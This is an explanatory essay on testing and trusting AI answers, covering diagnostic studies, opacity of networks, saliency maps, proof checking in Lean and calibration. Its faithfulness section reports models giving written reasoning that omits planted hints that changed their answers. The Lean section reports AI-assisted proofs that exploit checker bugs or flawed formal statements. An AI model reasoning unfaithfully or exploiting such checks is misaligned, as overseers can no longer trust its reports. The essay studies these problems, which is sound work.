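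The physicians also had to keep their cameras off, because AMIE had no face. This made the comparison more equal but took away one way for them to build trust. The actors still leaned towards the physicians for rapport, though not significantly, and they preferred AMIE's explanations.

The newer study used newer models, but it also replaced patients with actors following scripts and had physicians work without AMIE's notes. Any of these changes could have widened the gap between AMIE and physicians, so the two studies don't show that AMIE overtook physicians in the months between them.

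### Objections to the case tests

A language model may have been trained on cases from a medical journal and might have memorized the answers. In their 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases published before and after o1-preview's training data ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. That difference could easily be chance, but judging by the percentages, there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out some help from memory. The hospital records from Boston are stronger evidence that the model did not need memorized answers.

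Nori and colleagues kept their 56 newest cases hidden from the developers until the program was finished. Most had appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. This is good evidence that the 2025 result did not come from memorized cases. But a model released in 2026 may have been trained on cases published in 2025, so researchers will need new cases to repeat the check.

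The journal cases are also unusually difficult, and none involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint. A program that suspects a rare disease in everyone could do well on such cases but cause much needless testing in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases partly address this objection. Physicians scored about 11 points higher on them than on the journal cases, while the program scored three points lower. The gap shrank from 47 points to 33.5, which suggests that the unusual cases had exaggerated it.

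Even the emergency cases do not fairly represent the people who come to an emergency department. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they came from admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded those who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected 13 reference diagnoses. If the unreviewed records had errors at the same rate, nearly one in five of their reference diagnoses would be wrong, and a physician who diagnosed every case correctly would lose marks on those cases.

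The gatekeeper also differs from real tests and patients. When it invents a missing test result, it makes the result fit the case, whereas real results are sometimes misleading. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and misunderstand questions. Physicians have learned to deal with this, so leaving it out may favour the program. The review of the gatekeeper's replies reduces the concern about leaked diagnoses, but it doesn't show that the gatekeeper answers like a patient.

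Text leaves out what a physician can see and hear. Brodeur and colleagues accept this limit and call for tests that include, for example, a patient's distress and the scans themselves. Nagda and colleagues show that one program, AMIE, can use some of this information. But its diagnoses were about equally accurate by video and by text chat, so the words of the actors playing patients may have contained most of the information it needed. Actors can imitate pain or a stiff shoulder, but not yellow skin or an abnormal heartbeat, so the study could not test whether AMIE would miss many of the most important signs.

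### Whether patients do better

A better diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. Two possible diagnoses may require the same treatment, or a physician may already be giving the right treatment while waiting for test results. A program may also catch a dangerous illness but cause complications by prompting unnecessary procedures in other people. To find out whether the benefits outweigh the harm, researchers would have to randomise patients, physicians or clinics, as in the MASAI mammography trial, and compare deaths, complications, delays in treatment, return visits and unnecessary tests.

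Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 2% of emergency patients are seriously harmed by a wrong or late diagnosis, and a program would reduce this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Boston experiment had 76 patients.

None of the published studies of o1, MAI-DxO and AMIE is a randomised trial of patient outcomes. The AMIE clinic study, which Inc. Russia says appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, had no group of patients who went without the program. Microsoft has announced a study at Beth Israel that will test MAI-DxO on real patients instead of case files, and Spider's Web reported in October 2026 that the study could start within months. Researchers will compare the program's recommendations with physicians' decisions, but patients will receive their usual care, so the study will not show whether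 following the program's advice makes them healthier.

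## Why people cannot follow some machine answers

Researchers can compare a program with physicians or Go players without knowing how it reaches its answers. The person who receives an answer may want to know how the program reached it, but often nobody can explain. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge").

Most later writers start from the definition of epistemic opacity that Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", roughly everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are.

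Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which make more calculations than any person or group could follow, but neural networks fit his definition too. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Each network had 22 million weights, which would take more than eight months to read aloud at one a second.

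People can sometimes understand the result of a process that nobody can follow. A weather forecast comes from billions of calculations, but a forecaster can explain that it will rain because a cold front is coming. A list of all the steps also does not guarantee understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a complete record of how every molecule in a glass of water moved would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

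Other philosophers have amended the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits medicine well, because a physician may understand part of an answer. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from a person's limitations, so more skill would not remove it.

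### Unexplained, or beyond human understanding?

People may be unable to follow an answer because nobody has found the reason for it yet, or because no reason exists that a person could grasp. The difference matters to someone who has to use the answer. AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion looked inexplicable until Baker and Fan noticed which exchanges AlphaGo left out. So even if people have failed for a long time to explain an answer, that is weak evidence that no human could understand it.

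Two tests would give better evidence that an answer is beyond the concepts people now have. Researchers could measure all the features that experts can name, build the best possible predictor from those features, and see whether it still falls well short of the network when both learn from the same data. They could also show people thousands of examples, tell them after each guess whether they were right, and see whether they ever learn to make the distinction. If both attempts kept failing, the answer would probably be beyond current concepts, though somebody might still invent a better one. Ruling that out would require a proof that every accurate rule is too long for a person to hold in mind, which would be extremely hard to obtain for a network with millions of weights.

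### A search without a summary

A Go program's search may favour a move because of thousands of lines of play that have nothing simple in common. Suppose Black's best move wins slightly more often than the alternative, and White has ten sensible replies. After one reply the stone helps Black capture a group, after another it protects a corner, and after a third it matters only 40 moves later. The search averages all these results into one number, the Q in AlphaGo's formula, which doesn't show why each line went well.

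A player can explain a move briefly when the same cause decides most of the lines of play that the program examined, as when the move saves a large group from capture. When no single cause decides most of them, the player can ask the program to print any line, but reading them all would take days and still not produce a principle for the next game. This may partly explain why AlphaGo's move 37 seems mysterious.

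### Many weak signals

A network can also reach a reliable judgement by adding up signals that are almost worthless separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network takes 100 independent measurements from a scan, and each is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher in sick people than in healthy people. If the network adds n of them together, then

AUC = Φ(0.2 × √n / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The gap between the two groups grows in proportion to n, while the random spread grows only in proportion to √n.

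| Measurements added | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

A radiologist who asked for the three most important measurements would get a truthful answer but could do little better than guess with those three alone. Real measurements overlap, so adding more helps less than in this example. The pancreatic cancer program REDMOD uses hundreds of texture measurements and may work partly by combining many weak ones.

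### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Sometimes a network responds to a feature that specialists do not see. Poplin and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. In both groups the AUC for sex was 0.97, which means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, the networks would pick out the man's 97% of the time.

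In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 ophthalmologists were shown one male and one female retina side by side and picked the male one 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Korot and colleagues' network did the same kind of task with an AUC of 0.93. It was still right 77% of the time on 714 photographs that the team had rejected as too poor to grade.

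Researchers have tried several ways to find the feature. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that seemed to matter for each prediction and showed 100 images to ophthalmologists who did not know what the network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks trained for the purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97.

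Delavari and colleagues trained their own network, studied visualisations of what it responded to, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of these held up on 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held up again on another 400. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. After a lesson of about 15 minutes on these differences, with practice, the ophthalmologists scored far higher than before.

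So people could learn at least part of the signal once somebody had pointed it out. That part may be small, because the network that supplied the guesses had an AUC of only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) combined 42 measurements, including the angles of the main vessels and the colour around the optic disc, and report an AUC of 0.80 for sex. They compare the gap between this and 0.97 to the difficulty of explaining the moves of Go and shogi programs.

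The gap does not prove that the rest is beyond human understanding. Yamashita and colleagues had photographs of 1,653 healthy eyes from one Japanese island, a tiny fraction of what Poplin and colleagues used, and a network trained on so few photographs might also have scored much lower. Testing both methods on the same photographs would show how much of the gap comes from missing features.

### Race in an X-ray

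Patients' self-reported race is a social category, and radiologists do not expect to see it in an X-ray. When asked to identify it, they have done no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks that could identify it, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

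Gichoya and colleagues then tested one explanation after another. They checked whether other information about the patient could predict race by itself, and whether the networks still worked on chest X-rays after they had removed or damaged part of the image:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
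| X-rays with no abnormal findings | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| X-rays without bone density information | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the areas marked by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or more |

No single part of the image was essential. One ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly the same result, and the networks still did better than chance on a version reduced to four by four pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not name a feature that explained the networks' success.

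This pattern would make sense if the signal were a property of the whole image, such as the distribution of light and dark, which depends partly on how staff take the X-ray and how the machine processes it. Later work supports this idea. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), researchers have predicted race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, and have found that the patient's position during the X-ray contributes a great deal. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) also links AI's ability to predict race to the way staff take the images. But the signal cannot all come from differences between hospitals or machines, because Gichoya and colleagues got similar results with images from one hospital or one type of equipment.

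Networks may also use different information to predict race from different kinds of image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that in MRI scans of the heart, most of the signal lay outside the heart, in places such as the fat under the skin. To check this, the researchers removed the heart from the images, and a network could still predict race accurately. Race prediction from heart ultrasound was less accurate and did not carry over well between hospitals. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes these predictions to other characteristics that happened to differ between the groups.

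A network that can predict race does not necessarily use race when it detects disease. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, froze the weights of a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal numbers. The AUC was 0.86, so those numbers contained information about race. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* found about as much of this information in a network trained on everyday photographs as in networks trained to diagnose a single disease, and concluded that the diagnostic networks had learned to rely on race only slightly, if at all.

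### Concepts without names

Training preserves any distinction that reduces a network's error, even if people have no word for it. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues looked for such distinctions by building an image generator with adjustable controls for the features that affected a network's answer. They could then change one feature at a time, watch the answer change, and ask a panel of specialists what they saw.

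Some of the features were familiar, such as wider retinal veins in smokers. Others were easy to name but unexpected. For example, thicker eyeliner made a network more likely to predict low haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, probably because women are more likely to wear eyeliner and to have low haemoglobin. In some cases the specialists could see the image change in an animation but could not clearly describe the change or suggest a reason for it.

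These last cases are the best candidates for concepts that people lack, but they could also be mixtures of several ordinary features that the generator did not separate. If specialists could learn from examples to recognise the change in new images, they would have acquired the concept even without a name for it. Researchers have similarly taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

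### What a saliency map explains

A saliency map, also called a heat map, is a common way to explain a network's answer about an image. In the simplest kind, a computer calculates how much the network's score S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly:

importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. Suppose an image has only two pixels and S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.001, so the map shows the first as 30 times as important. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, makes the calculation for one of the network's later layers, which gives a smoother map of larger regions.

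A map of this kind can be misleading even when the computer has calculated it correctly. Suppose a network gives its maximum score if it finds either of two tumours. In a patient with both, slightly altering one doesn't change the score, because the other keeps it at the maximum. The map can then leave both tumours dark.

Lang and colleagues point out that even a good map shows only which part of the image the network is responding to, not which feature of that part. If a map highlights the optic disc, the relevant feature could be the disc's size, colour or edge, or the vessels that cross it. The specialist has to guess, and may easily choose the feature they would have looked for themselves.

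Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained its answer should change completely. The maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). This can happen if a map mostly traces the edges of objects, which also makes it look sensible whatever the network is doing. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed training a network on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing real to learn, and checking whether its maps differ from those of a properly trained network.

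*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. In one modified test, each image contained two objects, and only one determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method can therefore be useful, but a hospital could not assume that it would work on a new kind of scan. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that it identifies the right cause.

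Delavari and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that had failed. This does little harm to their conclusions, because they used the maps only to form hypotheses, which they then tested on photographs not used to make the maps. A physician who looks at a map beside one patient's scan has no such second test.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) concluded in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods were unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy, more transparent or less biased. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing a system to find its flaws. This distinction is sensible because an auditor can compare thousands of explanations and test suspicious patterns with experiments. Others still defend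 explanations in medicine, including Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

### Whether written reasoning drove the answer

Language models seem to avoid this problem because they can explain their answers in words. Many now write out a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

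A common way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to plant a hint. Suppose a model answers an exam question with "pneumonia". The researchers ask again, but add that a professor thinks the answer is heart failure, and the model switches to heart failure. If its reasoning discusses the patient's swollen ankles but never mentions the professor, it has left out what changed the answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on such hints, they often mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result as part of extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

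Some results are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length, although the test covered only one kind of hint. A planted hint is also unusually easy to omit, because a model can use it without working anything out.

Other tests alter the model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rephrasing it or replacing it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the answer did not depend on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports an experiment with inserted mistakes. How much the written steps influenced what followed depended on the difficulty of the task, and the model sometimes bypassed them completely.

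*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning. The written reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must contain everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. To measure this, the researchers block the model's access to the question or the reasoning while it produces the answer, and compare the results with the answer it gives when it has both. If the model gives the same answer from the question alone, the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards, however convincing it sounds.

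*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model cannot reach the answer without it. This is to be expected because a model makes a limited number of calculations for each word it produces, so in a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In an easy problem, it can settle on the answer almost immediately. One of the 2026 studies it summarises found that some models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

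A model's final answer may also differ from what the model wrote while working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found such differences in several openly available models. This is a problem for a physician who receives a diagnosis and a neat justification but never sees the working.

Most of these experiments used planted hints or exam questions, so their percentages do not measure how often a diagnostic program in a hospital gives unfaithful reasons. The experiments do show that physicians cannot judge whether reasons are faithful by how good they sound. A good argument is still useful even if it did not produce the diagnosis, because a physician can check its claims, such as whether a blood test rules out a clot.

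### Doctors who cannot say how they know

An experienced physician may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and a Go professional may reject a move because the shape looks wrong. These judgements are also opaque, even to the people who make them, because nobody can list everything that goes into them. People also sometimes sincerely explain a decision with reasons that did not lead to it. If patients accept such judgements from a doctor, it may seem unfair to demand a fuller explanation from a program.

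Doctors share most of their concepts with their colleagues. When a radiologist says that part of a lung looks hazy, another can look at the same place and disagree. Doctors also have a fair idea of which cases people find difficult, but this is a poor guide to when the retina networks will fail, because the networks can often predict sex correctly from photographs that specialists consider too poor to grade. The gap between doctors and networks can shrink. After 15 minutes of teaching, the ophthalmologists in Vancouver could use some of the distinctions that the network had suggested.

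Colleagues can also question a doctor, for example by asking what finding would change the diagnosis. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because researchers can question a network too. Lang and colleagues changed one feature at a time and recorded their networks' new answers, which is more systematic than any questioning of a doctor could be. But this took a specially trained image generator and a panel of experts, so a radiologist with a risk score and a patient waiting cannot do it. Lang and colleagues also warn that their method may not explain a particular answer. A language model will reply to questions, but its replies may be as unfaithful as its written reasoning.

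Finally, a careless doctor can be held responsible, for example by losing their licence, and a program cannot. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen makes the related argument that science depends on trust between scientists, and that no existing theory satisfactorily extends this trust to AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that scientists can trust results produced with AI without full transparency. Responsibility and transparency are in any case separate matters. A hospital can take responsibility for a program that nobody understands, and making every step of a program clear would not make the program responsible for a patient's death. The need for responsibility is a good reason to make some person or organisation accountable for a program's mistakes, but it does not require the program to explain its answers.

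## Checking an answer that nobody can follow

Someone who cannot follow how a machine reached an answer may still be able to check it, and checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A person factoring 8,633 by hand might try 23 prime numbers before finding that 89 divides it. Anyone can then confirm the answer by multiplying 89 × 97, without knowing how the first person found it.

Other answers are much harder to check. To prove that a Go move wins, a player needs a good response to every possible reply, and within a few moves there are far too many to go through. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but the doctor has to know where to put the needle. Where a formal proof is possible, it is the strongest check. The next best is to see what happens, followed by comparing a system's stated confidence with how often it has been right. A second AI system's opinion is the easiest check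 to get, but usually the weakest.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that software can check every step. A small part of Lean called the kernel starts from a few axioms and checks that each step follows from them or from earlier steps. It can do this whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and even if nobody understands it.

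The longest proof people have written is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians produced it in more than 500 articles, totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work confirmed the theorem, although parts of the published argument did not work as printed. Most of the problems were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but at 34 points the formal proof had to depart from the published one in a noteworthy way.

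In that case people had found the proof first, but on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean because a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

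Other mathematicians took a day to confirm the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their four tests. First, the statement had to be the right one, so they used a version that specialists had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, two independent tools checked that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the Mathlib statement. Fourth, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had to accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the library compiled without errors and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with a tool built on Claude, the model that had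 helped find the proof. The other people who compiled the library got the same proof file, so the confirmation does not rest on his checks alone.

Several checkers are necessary because a checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to a developer's account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug allowed a "proof" of any statement. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

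Flaws outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in how it handled text. Alpöge's library used an affected version of Lean, so it mattered that other checkers had examined an exported copy of his proof.

Developers have since written checkers that are formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he built one of the two used on the Riemann proof. He says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

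### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A checker verifies that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writing it in Lean left out "positive", a program could refute it in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for one of Paul Erdős's open problems by exploiting a mistake of this kind in the formal version.

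The statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check the statement even when they can't follow the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents proved the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate results. According to Anthropic, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal. To check that the agents proved the right theorem, a person has to read that line and make sure its terms have their usual meaning.

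The task is harder when a statement depends on many complicated definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Five physicists agreed to examine the work before its release. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the formal proof ran to about a million lines and that the physicists did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer had confirmed that the proof was valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists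 devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, still objected. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the problem excludes one weak kind of existence result unless other methods establish further properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI produced this kind. He does not claim that any step in the proof is invalid. Further checking of the proof could not settle the disagreement, because it is about which theorem counts as a solution to the problem.

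A formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but anyone who studies the paper is studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

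Checking is still very valuable. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. Xena also warns that in many cases nobody has systematically applied the four tests to the code OpenAI did supply.

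The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how a checked answer can become one that people understand. It implies that on random data, a quantum computer cannot solve a problem with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found a proof on its third day. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) ("A startup says an unreleased Anthropic AI solved a problem") reports that the proof checker Lean verified the four final theorems, but that one of them depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised. The startup also told readers to check that the Lean statement matched the published conjecture.

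Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, said that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he added that a group of leading researchers who had seen the proof early had explained the result. Their explanation hardly changes how likely the theorem is to be true, but mathematicians can now use its ideas on other problems. Researchers increasingly prove a result first and explain it later. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that people were using Lean to claim theorems before writing them up in a form others could follow.

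### Waiting for the outcome

Most answers in Go and medicine have no formal proof, so people have to check them by their results. This requires an observable outcome, a fair comparison and usually many cases, because luck easily hides a small effect, though a large one shows up quickly.

Suppose an engine recommends an unusual opening move and claims that it wins 52% of games between equal players, while the standard move wins 50%. A professional tries it and wins. If she had thought the two rates equally likely for the new move, the chance that 52% is correct is now

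0.52 / (0.52 + 0.50) = 51%

so one win has told her almost nothing. Even 52 wins in 100 games would raise the chance only to 52%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of d over a 50% win rate, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, she needs about

games = 1.96 / d²

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of games:

| Claimed win rate | Gain | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
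| 70% | 20 points | 49 |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 |
| 55% | 5 points | 784 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,900 |
| 51% | 1 point | 19,600 |

A professional who played 50 serious games a year would take 98 years to play the 4,900 games needed to test the two-point claim. An engine can play that many games against itself much faster, but those games only show how good the move is when engines play the rest of the game. If the engine misjudges a type of position that the move often leads to, it may misplay that position for both sides.

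In medicine, the outcomes that would reveal a program's mistakes are often missing. Doctors investigate the patients a program flags and send the rest home, so they discover false alarms quickly but learn of missed cancers only if symptoms appear. A biopsy can also miss a small tumour if the needle goes into healthy tissue beside it, so a positive biopsy is much stronger evidence than a negative one.

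### Whether 80% confidence means 80%

A doctor who has to decide today cannot wait for the patient's outcome, but can look at what happened to earlier patients who received similar answers. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, someone has to collect the answers before the outcomes are known, sort them by confidence and count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic program has this record:

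| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 200 | 144 | 72% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| All | 400 | 287 | 72% |

The program is about right when it is unsure and overconfident when it is sure. If its 80% answers really were correct 80% of the time, chance would usually move the count no more than 11 either way from 160, so 144 is hard to blame on bad luck. With only ten such answers, seven correct would have been unremarkable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is

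(100 × 2 + 200 × 8 + 100 × 10) / 400 = 7 percentage points

A hospital can correct for this without knowing anything about how the program works, by reading its "80%" as 72%.

A single case almost never shows whether a system is calibrated. After Lee Sedol won a game against AlphaGo in 2016, Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, said that AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after Lee's move 78. The loss doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because a calibrated program should lose about three in ten of the games in which it gives that estimate.

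Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 1% of the people at a clinic have a disease, a program that gives everyone a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify who has it. A good overall record can also hide errors in opposite directions. The program's 80% answers might be correct 84% of the time in men and 60% of the time in women, and the table above would show only the combined figure, 72%.

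The record also applies only to the setting where it was collected. If a hospital starts using a program on patients who are less often ill than those it was tested on, its risk estimates will tend to be too high. Further training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after its initial training, but much less so after the later training that made it a helpful assistant.

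### Asking a second system

A second AI system can check an answer immediately, even when there is no formal statement to prove and no outcome to observe. How much its agreement is worth depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions:

| | Unrelated errors | Half of each system's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
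| They disagree | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When AI systems share errors, they agree more often, which looks reassuring, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Two programs may learn from the same scans, including mislabelled ones, and two language models have usually read much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, the figure would be 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

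This problem affects proof checkers less because they are developed separately from the language models whose proofs they check and work in a completely different way. In the Fermat project, Claude agents checked one another's statements and could all have misread a definition in the same way. But Lean's kernel checked their proofs, and a person had written the final goal.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who could not solve the problem alone. Each system looks for the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge has to follow only that step. One might claim that a blood test rules out a clot, and the other might reply that the test is unreliable after surgery. The judge can look up that fact without working through the whole diagnosis. The method depends on lies being harder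 to defend than to refute.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could see only six pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters argued about a question on a story that they had read but the judge could not see. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% when the judges were other language models, and from 60% to 88% when they were people. Much of this improvement may have come from showing the judge relevant passages, because the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Debate may therefore help less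 when a doctor is checking an unexplained diagnosis, since the doctor often already has all the patient's records.

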